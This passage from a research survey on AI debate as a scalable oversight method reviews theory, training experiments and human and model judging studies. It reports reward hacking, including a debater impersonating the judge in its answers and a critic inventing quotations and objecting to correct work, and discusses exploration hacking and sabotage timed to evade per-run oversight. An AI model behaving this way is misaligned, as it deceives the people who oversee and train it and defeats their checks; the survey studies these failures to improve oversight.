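Debate still has an advantage for arguments that are too long to write out. The single-system protocols require everyone to agree on the complete calculation before they start. In the October 2026 protocol, Alice works out the details of a claim only if Bob picks it, so nobody has to write out most of the argument.

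### Which arguments are stable

Many empirical conclusions are stable because they rest on more evidence than they need. If 80 of 99 good studies show that a drug works, several could be flawed without changing the conclusion. Some legal cases are similar because many documents and witnesses support the same conclusion. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* argues that stability is a reasonable requirement when human judgments are imprecise, because nobody should trust a conclusion that depends on many such judgments being exactly right.

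Stability concerns only whether the sub-claims are true, but the debaters and the judge also have to agree on how the sub-claims settle the conclusion. If most papers on a subject share the same mistaken method, a debate can correctly establish that most of them support an assumption even though the assumption is false. The error would be in the rule "believe what most papers say", and checking more papers for support wouldn't reveal it.

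Long proofs are the hard case because a single false step invalidates a proof, and Bob has to find it. Splitting the proof more finely doesn't help. If Alice divides a proof of about a million steps into two halves, ρ is only 2, because Bob has an even chance of choosing the half with the error. But reaching a single step takes 20 such splits, and the factors of 2 multiply to 2<sup>20</sup>, which is again about a million.

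Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks less fragile through redundancy, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it doesn't make one false step easier to find. If a proof has 100 steps and nine people judge each, changing five of the 900 answers (about 0.6%) can still reverse the conclusion, compared with one of 100 answers (1%) when one person judges each step.

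*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests a possible way around the problem for mathematics. Debaters could write mathematical sub-claims in a form that Lean can check, and use debate only for claims that call for human judgment. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so it doesn't matter that a single error would invalidate it. This would work well if the important questions divided neatly into precise mathematics and conclusions with plenty of evidence, but the paper describes that division as an optimistic hope.

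Some questions belong to neither group. Brown-Cohen and colleagues began their 2023 paper with legal contracts, in which a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. No formal program can decide whether a contract reflects what its parties intended, and one bad clause can ruin it. But a contract is short enough for Alice to justify every clause, so doubly-efficient debate could handle it. A claim that a very large computer system has no serious security weakness is harder to defend. It may depend on millions of separate judgments about how people will use the system and what attackers might try. None of the three protocols gives an honest debater a feasible way to win an argument this long when a single mistake can make the claim false.

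## Whether training leads debaters to honesty

Even if debate has an honest equilibrium, training still has to move the debaters to it from the habits they picked up earlier. Training can get stuck at a dishonest strategy if every small change lowers the reward, or it can reach honest play and then drift away. Irving and colleagues didn't test this in their experiment with handwritten digits, because they didn't train the debaters. Instead, a search program with full access to the judge chose each move by trying out 10,000 continuations.

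### How honest debaters could go back to lying

A simple model shows how the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies and then lose to a liar, could happen even if honesty is an equilibrium. Suppose there are three ways to play:

- A *checking* debater is honest and looks for lies in the opponent's statements.
- A *trusting* debater is honest but no longer knows how to find lies.
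- A *liar* defends false answers.

Debaters who check beat liars 80% of the time, and debaters who trust lose to liars 80% of the time. When two honest debaters face each other, each wins half the time.

When everyone checks, a liar wins 20% of its debates, so nobody has a reason to lie. But with no liars, a trusting debater would also win half of its debates, so the reward doesn't favour checking and the skill can fade. If a share *t* of opponents are trusting and the rest check, a liar wins 0.2(1 − *t*) + 0.8*t* of its debates, which is more than half once *t* is above 50%. Lying then spreads until the reward favours checking again, and the cycle can start over.

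A slight disadvantage to checking makes this worse. Statements are short, so a debater that uses words to check its opponent's claims has fewer left for its own. If this lets trusting debaters beat checking ones 51% of the time, the game no longer has an honest equilibrium. In its only equilibrium, debaters lie about 1.6% of the time, just often enough to make checking worthwhile.

Developers can try to prevent the cycle by training debaters against a pool of opponents from earlier stages of training. In the version where checking carries no penalty, if 1% of opponents are liars from earlier stages and the rest are honest, a checking debater wins 0.6 percentage points more often than a trusting one, so training still slightly rewards checking. The first AlphaGo program used such a pool, but later versions did not. Irving and colleagues say a pool is not guaranteed to work.

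They also describe two ways training could be safe from serious deception. The debaters might stay honest throughout, or a debater that suddenly started deceiving the judge might lose and learn to stop. If only the first is true, they think training is probably unstable, because nothing would correct a large lapse in honesty.

### Matched opponents and nearly optimal play

Self-play matches the debaters' abilities by giving both the same network, but it doesn't make their positions equal. For example, whoever speaks first may have an advantage. Irving and colleagues suggest having both debaters speak simultaneously, holding each debate twice with the order reversed, or giving the disadvantaged side extra points, as Go players do. They also propose letting each debater see the other's internal activations (the numbers its network computes) from earlier turns. This would make deliberate lies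 trivial to discover, although the opponent would still have to refute them in front of the judge.

No practical system will play optimally, so supervisors also need to know how nearly optimal debaters behave. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters would sometimes miss arguments but wouldn't intentionally mislead the judge, though they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

How strongly training discourages lying depends on the size of the refutation advantage. If the best lie wins 49% of debates against an honest opponent, a debater that lies on every question wins only one percentage point less often than an honest one would. Training could come within a point of optimal play and still produce a debater that always lies. If the best lie wins only 10%, always lying lowers the debater's win rate by 40 points, and even fairly crude training should discourage it.

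Debaters may also lie because they are losing. In Go, a player who is behind may start a risky fight, since a heavy defeat counts no more than a narrow one. A debater in a weak position might gamble on a lie for the same reason, or it might search harder for a subtle but true argument. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for a graded score, so that a gamble that worsens the average result also lowers the expected reward.

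When both debaters give wrong answers, the judge must still pick one, and training then reinforces it. *Empirical Progress on Debate* says researchers have done little work on how to choose between two wrong answers so that the choice pushes a model in the right direction.

### Debaters trained on short stories

The first clear success in training debaters came from Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debaters argued about multiple-choice questions on short stories. One defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Each debater made an opening speech, then a second after seeing the opponent's first.

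The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small language model. It first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then went through two rounds of self-play. At each turn it wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. Each speech's score was the judge's average confidence in the debater's answer at the end, and training made the debater more likely to produce the higher-scoring speech.

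The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues had trained on human verdicts. Without this training, it agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time.

Self-play raised the debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge was also four percentage points more accurate when it read debates between the stronger debaters, though training had rewarded them only for winning. In consultancy, the judge accepted the adviser's answer 36% of the time before self-play training and 50% afterwards, but was no more accurate.

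Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy to find out where the benefit came from:

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy, averaged over stages of training |
|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for one answer | 68% |
| Two advisers separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Two advisers together, neither having seen the other's case | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

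Most of the nine-point difference between a single adviser and a debate comes from hearing both sides. Only the other two points could come from refutation, and Arnesen and colleagues suggest that these may instead reflect better habits learned in debate training. They also found that judges were just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech and could not reply to the other.

The debaters learned better habits than the advisers. By the end of training they quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the advisers quoted less and mostly repeated themselves. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o judge (correlation of 0.98). For advisers the correlation was 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned what convinced one particular judge.

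This experiment shows that training debaters to win can help a judge, but it doesn't test whether debaters become honest. Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers, so the same model practised defending true and false ones equally often. The judge became more accurate because the model improved more at defending true answers than false ones.

### Training against a weaker judge

The main evidence about learnability now comes from a larger Google DeepMind experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting mistakes in how the reward is calculated. In this experiment, Alice chose her own answers, so training could change how often they were right.

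The tasks were competition mathematics problems with known answers. Alice wrote a solution, and Bob criticised it within a word limit. A judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remainder. Alice and Bob were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose parameters stayed fixed. It could solve about 67% of the validation problems (those kept out of training) by itself. Alice started slightly below this level but soon passed it.

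The researchers used the known answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for being correct. Another comparison kept the judge but removed Bob.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without Bob | 72.6% |
| Judge, after Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the known answers. The difference in peak accuracy is only about two points, and the reported statistics overstate its certainty because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

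The two setups differed more in how accuracy changed during training than in peak accuracy. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy rose quickly and then fell, while her reward kept rising. She had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With Bob, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak. This stability is useful on tasks without known answers, where developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

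Part of this difference could come from slower learning. The researchers set the learning rate for debate at a quarter of the rate for the run without Bob, and only half of each batch of debates trained Alice to solve problems. She may have had less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge. A run without Bob at the same slow pace would help show how much of the difference comes from slower learning.

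### What the critic learned

Bob did not become honest. Early in training he often admitted that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. In most runs he had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but he received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected one, and his behavior came to follow the reward. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped and to quibble about the wording of problems. With a judge that the researchers had deliberately weakened, he often invented quotations from Alice's solution.

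Bob earns nothing by agreeing with Alice when she is right, so the rules encourage him to object anyway. The same is true whenever one debater answers first. The game can still improve Alice's answers if Bob's false objections succeed less often than his true ones.

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* concludes that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. It also acknowledges that a short limit can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake. The developers of a system that argued about medicine or policy might have to find many such biases without known answers to check the judge's decisions against.

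Another experiment helps explain why Bob didn't learn more. The researchers kept Alice's model fixed and used the known answers to reward Bob in one of two ways. When they rewarded him for classifying her solutions correctly, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The model could therefore recognise many wrong answers, but had difficulty learning how to convince the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade. This result is discouraging for the refutation advantage, because Bob was being rewarded for helping the judge find the truth.

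Training may also find general tricks more easily than true answers. When the researchers trained models on only a fifth of the problems, a model rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems, while a model rewarded by the judge lost less of its ability to win reward. They think this may be because a judge's weaknesses are similar across all questions, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. A dishonest debater may therefore have less to learn than an honest one.

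One result looks more favourable to honesty. When the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, training overcame the instruction, and she reached about her usual peak accuracy. They think solving the problem was an easier way to win. However, the same thing happened without Bob, so the result does not depend on refutation. The test was also mild, because a model that had acquired a dishonest goal in earlier training might be harder to change than one following an instruction.

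The researchers looked for cycles by pairing each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and found no clear sign of any. Alice seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and Bob after about 25%. The versions were only 5% of the training run apart, so the test could miss a slower cycle. Bob also had little chance to forget how to find mistakes, because he criticised every solution and Alice still got about a quarter of the validation problems wrong.

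More debate helped when the judge was weaker. To weaken the judge, the researchers prevented it from reasoning before it answered and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words. Alice's accuracy and the judge's reliability held up best when she could reply to Bob, less well when only Bob could respond, and worst without him. Even so, Alice's replies included words in capital letters and accusations against Bob. With the stronger judge, adding her reply made no difference.

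*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also discusses a concurrent experiment in which another group used a smaller model and easier mathematics problems. Alice's accuracy improved there too, but Bob increasingly exploited the judge with spurious criticisms. Together, the experiments suggest that debate training can make answers more accurate without making the debate more honest.

### A safety case built on debate

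A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre on tasks that would take a person roughly one to three weeks. It returns a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as a paper with false results.

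Their argument has four premises, and the refutation advantage helps with only one of them:

| Premise | Does the refutation advantage support it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game. | No. Training may never find the winning replies to lies. |
| 2. Near any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers to only a small fraction of questions. | Yes, if the judge is reliable and an honest debater can find the replies. |
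| 3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use. | No. New tasks may lead to new behaviour. |
| 4. Errors at this rate can't cause unacceptable harm. | No. This depends on what the system is able to do. |

Buhl and colleagues divide the second premise into two parts, both based on an imagined, impossibly long process in which a simulated human judge settles every argument and counterargument. The first part is that debate reaches nearly the same answers as this process. That requires an efficient honest strategy, because an obfuscated argument could win a debate even though the full process would expose it. The second part is that the full process would reach the truth. It can fail if human judges share a bias, or if no sequence of arguments can justify some true answer.

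The first premise is about learnability. When further training brings little improvement, developers know that the debaters have stopped finding better strategies, but not whether better ones exist. In the DeepMind experiment, Alice's accuracy levelled off below the level the same model reached when trained using the known answers. Buhl and colleagues cite a proof that computers can quickly find the equilibria of small games whose strategies fit in a table. They call this weak evidence because a neural network's strategies don't fit in one.

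They are particularly worried about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training can't reinforce them. Suppose Bob knows how to expose a certain kind of lie but never does so because he doesn't want people to learn about it. Training can reward only what he actually says, so it can't reinforce exposing the lie, even if the refutation advantage is strong.

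Buhl and colleagues don't have a reliable way to rule this out, which they describe as a major gap. One of their ideas is to keep Alice fixed and continue training Bob against her. If he can't reduce her reward by much, this is some evidence that she wasn't holding back better strategies. Another is to use a model that developers already trust to estimate how much reward further exploration should bring.

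For the third premise, they propose continuing to train the model while the system is in use. Debates would test every answer and action, and developers would update the model at regular intervals. They would also train a version of the model to check each finished paper, and would accept the paper only if it passed several debates.

The fourth premise requires that a few bad actions can't do serious damage. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage takes ten bad actions in one run. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But an agent could behave perfectly in nine runs out of ten, take ten bad actions in the other, and still have an average error rate of 0.1%. Buhl and colleagues assume that the remaining errors may be as harmful as possible, and say their argument works only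 if separate runs can't coordinate. This agent wouldn't need to communicate between runs, because it could choose at random when to misbehave. Supervisors would therefore need a limit on errors in each run as well as a low average.

Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques are enough to turn the sketch into a strong safety argument. They hope it could eventually support using early, carefully confined systems for alignment research. If a single bad action could cause a disaster, the fourth premise would be false by definition, and retraining the system afterwards would come too late.

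## What two-sided debate experiments have found

Most debate experiments involve no training. Researchers choose questions whose answers they know, have two debaters argue for different answers, and count how often a judge picks the right one. They compare this with the judge's accuracy in another condition, such as consultancy or answering alone. The results are mainly evidence about the refutation advantage.

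### Pixels and short stories

In Irving and colleagues' 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the judge was an image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 48.2% of the time from four pixels and 59.4% from six. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 85.2% of the games with four pixels and 88.9% with six.

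In those games, the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. In another version without this commitment, the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit, and the honest side's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The honest side did much better when it knew which lie it had to refute. In the four-pixel game without a commitment, it also did better when it moved second, winning 68.4% of the time compared with 51.0% when it moved first.

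The first debates in ordinary language were disappointing. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues published *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Carro and colleagues describe these debates as short, which leaves little room for the debaters to answer each other.

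*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports the first clear success. Researchers at New York University also used QuALITY, but chose science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Most of the 19 participants belonged to the university's debate team. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Each could write 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of them quoted from the story, and the software highlighted exact quotations so the judge knew they were real. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. In consultancy, the adviser had as much space per round as two debaters combined.

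| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% |
| Debate between two copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% |

All four conditions used human judges. The ten-point advantage for human debate is barely significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also introduced consultancy only in June, four months after they began collecting debates, so the two conditions differed in timing and in who took part. Debates were more efficient, however, taking 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0 for consultancy, and showing the judge only 3.5% of the story.

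Judges were no more accurate after a debate between GPT-4 debaters than after hearing a single GPT-4 adviser, perhaps because GPT-4 was bad at defending false answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser defended a false answer, compared with 74% when it defended a true one. When human advisers defended a false answer, judges were right only 60% of the time. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. About a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people.

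The researchers examined the roughly 25 wrong verdicts in human debates. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In consultancy, the most common problem was that the judge couldn't get a dishonest adviser to reveal the key evidence. The researchers expect this problem to get worse as advisers become more skilled, whereas better debaters should miss less evidence. But they acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too.

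*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and again hid the story from the judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges of these debates were right up to 88% of the time. When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. This is some of the most direct evidence for the refutation advantage, because the added persuasiveness helped the honest debaters more than the liars.

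*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found less benefit from debate. Its experiments used models in every role and included many questions with no hidden text. Carro and colleagues report that, on those questions, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. It could even make the judge less accurate when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

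### What a hidden text adds

Hiding the text from the judge lets researchers imitate a supervisor who knows less than the AI systems, even if the debaters are no cleverer than the judge. The judges also start with almost no opinion. In the New York University experiment, they began 91% of the debates with 45% to 55% confidence in each answer.

But the design also lets the judge verify quotes in a single step. If the debaters disagree about what a character said, one can quote the line and the software confirms that it is in the story. A liar can quote selectively or misinterpret a passage, but can't invent one. If the liar leaves out a sentence that changes the meaning, the honest debater can quote it. The pixels in the digit game worked the same way. These experiments therefore show that honest debaters usually win when such facts are available, but not what happens when the judge has to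 take the last disputed claim on trust.

Debaters can also help a judge who cannot see the text by supplying information from it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, report that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the passage. They take this as a sign that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge check an argument. The short-story experiment by Arnesen and colleagues is consistent with this, since most of the benefit came from hearing both sides and very little from the debaters' replies.

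The stories are also short, averaging about 6,300 tokens (words or parts of words). Both debaters can read the whole text, so a liar has few ways to hide an error from the opponent. Obfuscated arguments work only when the subject is too large for either debater to search.

Hidden texts have real counterparts, such as a huge collection of documents or a large computer program that a supervisor might ask AI systems about. Software could verify quotations from either. The results apply best to questions that a few quotations can settle.

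### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate works when judges already have strong opinions. They chose 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

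Two copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The judge could question either. Both debaters could cite material from the web, and the researchers supplied the false side with misinformation. The judge couldn't open any of these sources, and so had no verified quotations, unlike the readers of the science fiction debates.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
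|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Each "all" figure covers 448 sessions. Debate made both groups about seven points more accurate. Consultancy barely changed average accuracy, but it made the mainstream judges much less accurate. They abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions and 8.6% of their debates. For sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was small enough that it could be due to chance.

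The debate judges were more practised and probably more careful than the consultancy judges, which weakens the comparison between the two. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then selected 51 of them for the debates, partly because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The selected judges' accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher, so they don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19, but careful people may learn more from any discussion. The improvement from 63.2% to 70.1% doesn't depend on this comparison, because it is the change in the same judges' accuracy from before to after each debate.

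### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues (2026) chose subjects on which most people have weak opinions, such as mirror life and exascale computing. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend them. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The judges chose a statement, read the debate, and chose again. The researchers told the judges not to look anything up, and the debaters had no source text to quote from.

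Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a single adviser, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%. As numbers of people, the results were:

| Condition | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 38 of 92 | 53 of 92 | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 41 of 80 | 39 of 80 | 16 | 18 |

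The debate group's initial accuracy was ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Its accuracy would also have risen towards 50% if people had guessed again at random after reading. But random guessing would have changed right and wrong answers at about the same rate. Debate corrected 19 of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer (35%) and misled four of the 38 who began with the right one (11%). A single adviser corrected 41% and misled 44%.

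The debate group's final accuracy was only about nine points higher than the consultancy group's, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups this small. The 16-point improvement is also the largest of three. Two other groups read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others, and they improved from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Across all three groups, correct answers rose from 157 out of 324 (48.5%) to 190 (58.6%), so about ten points is a better estimate of the gain than 16.

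The liars therefore won about 41% of these debates, although some of their claims were easy to disprove. In a debate about American policy on supersonic airliners, the honest debater said that Concorde had begun carrying passengers in 1976. The liar said that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. A search would have settled this, but a judge who had never heard of Concorde could only compare two confident statements. The liars' success shows how much honest debaters depend on facts the judge can check.

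Judges who felt sure after a debate were more often right. Those who saw a debate, including those who went on to discuss it, answered correctly 61.3% of the time overall and 74.0% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% without making them more accurate.

Combining verdicts also helped. For each debate, Carro and colleagues grouped the judges' answers into threes and took the majority. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

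The researchers wrote the statements themselves from sources such as NASA, and no subject experts checked them. The questions also test knowledge of facts, so the results are weak evidence about debates that require many steps of reasoning.

### When the judge is a model

Most training debates would have a model as the judge. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
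|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. The larger models had probably seen the facts in training, so the honest debater had little to teach them, but the liar could still talk them out of what they knew. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84% to 77%.

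The researchers created judges that began with wrong answers by instructing models to hold a false belief about the general topic. Claude Sonnet 4 got 13% of the specific questions right before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because a model that keeps its assigned belief may be following instructions rather than failing to recognise a good argument.

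Carro and colleagues also had panels of models discuss a debate after reading it. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was alone in holding the wrong answer gave it up 17.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that this could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The result is weak evidence against that premise, because the panel members were judges with assigned beliefs, not debaters trying to win, and the pattern reversed when the panels contained different models.

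Rahman and colleagues found better results with model judges. GPT-4o judged debates about COVID-19 correctly 69.8% of the time, about as often as people did. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers gave it the backgrounds and beliefs of their human judges and told the debaters about them. But the debaters were also GPT-4o, so these results don't show that a weaker model can judge a stronger one.

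In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was right 70.7% of the time after debates, 19 percentage points more than after consultancy. Carro and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-7B, but its accuracy fell after debates. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Rahman and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the adviser was wrong half the time, while Carro and colleagues compared it with the judge's own first answer. Debate can leave a judge more accurate than consultancy does and still less accurate than it was on its own.

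### Critics who choose their side

Elasky and colleagues removed the hidden text and the assigned lie. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic then decides whether to agree, and a weaker model, which sees the whole problem and the proposed solution, judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

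The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out the rule that transforms one grid of coloured squares into another. A computer can check the answers to both kinds, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

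| Problems | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in judge's score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The first depends on the wording of the judge's instructions, and fell to 7.3 points when the instructions were simpler.

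Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held for the three successful pairs and failed for the other two. First, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this, so the critic could not help. Second, the judge has to check what the critic says. For example, the critic might give an input on which a program fails, and a good judge would work through that input. The judges in the two unsuccessful pairs tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. When gpt-oss-20B heard only the proposer, it did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the cases it judged correctly. With a critic present, that fell to between 16% and 31%.

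The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. The unsuccessful pairs also included the weakest models, and neither worked on logic puzzles, so other differences could be responsible.

Where debate helped, judges approved a smaller share of wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. For training, this is more useful than a drop in rejections of correct solutions, because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces it.

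Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. With the successful pairs, further rounds left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. The mathematical case for debate depends on many rounds that each narrow the dispute, but a single objection was enough here, perhaps because the problems were small enough for one counterexample to settle them. In the science fiction debates, however, a quarter of the mistakes came from judges who stopped after one round.

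Nobody rewarded these critics for winning. They judged the solutions as well as they could, and when they were wrong, they had usually approved a bad solution rather than invented a fault in a good one. By contrast, in Google DeepMind's training experiment, a critic rewarded for defeating solutions learned to object to correct ones. Elasky and colleagues therefore tested whether an independent critic helps a weaker judge find mistakes, but not whether the judge could cope with a dishonest critic.

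### What assigned sides leave out

The researchers decided who would lie in every other experiment described here, except in part of the work by Kenton and colleagues. Irving and colleagues recommend this for experiments with people, who may prefer to tell the truth even when lying would help them win. Assigning the roles also guarantees that each debate has a lie to refute, but it doesn't test the question about equilibrium.

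The honest side may also win because the liars are bad at lying. Developers train models such as GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, which may make them worse at defending a falsehood. People can lie more skilfully, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* acknowledges that its human liars may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily. Someone reading the transcripts couldn't tell without inventing a better lie and guessing whether the judge would have believed it. An average of 84% also doesn't rule out questions on which a liar usually wins.

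Assigning sides makes consultancy look worse than an ordinary AI adviser, because the consultant has to defend a false answer half the time. In the New York University experiment, judges in consultancy were right 74% of the time overall and about 60% of the time when the human consultant was lying. If half the consultants were honest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with the honest ones. At those rates, judges would be right about 85% of the time with a consultant who was honest nine times out of ten, which is as good as debate. The comparison is still useful for a supervisor who fears that an adviser may be deceptive, but it doesn't show that debate beats an adviser who is usually truthful.

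Kenton and colleagues tried an intermediate design, in which one debater chooses its answer and the other has to oppose it. This is closer to how a developer would use debate, since a capable model will often choose the right answer. Elasky and colleagues went further and let the critic agree with the first debater. But if earlier training has already made the model truthful, its choice of the right answer is little evidence about the equilibrium of debate.

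### Why the results differ

The experiments with the strongest results differ from the rest most clearly in their use of hidden text. When debaters could use verified quotations from a story the judges couldn't read, human judges were right 84% to 88% of the time. Without a hidden story and verified quotations, they were right about 70% of the time on COVID-19 and 59% on unfamiliar technology. These experiments also used different questions and debaters, so the gap can't be attributed to quotations alone. But it is consistent with the theory, which requires a judge who can settle the last disputed claim, and with the finding that debate helps less when the judge can read the story.

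Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters. A judge as good as the debaters has little to learn, and one that is far weaker can't assess their arguments. The results of Kenton and colleagues fit this pattern. Human judges are an exception, since they know far less about the subjects than Claude Opus 4.5 and still benefited. One reason, Elasky and colleagues' results suggest, is that checking the arguments may matter as much as knowing the subject.

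Prior beliefs were less of an obstacle than researchers had feared. In the COVID-19 debates, sceptics and mainstream judges improved by almost the same amount. In the technology debates, people who began with a false general belief went from 20% to 44% correct on the specific questions, while those with a true belief went from 62% to 70%. The first group was still wrong more often than right, and three short turns may not be enough to correct a mistaken view of a whole subject.

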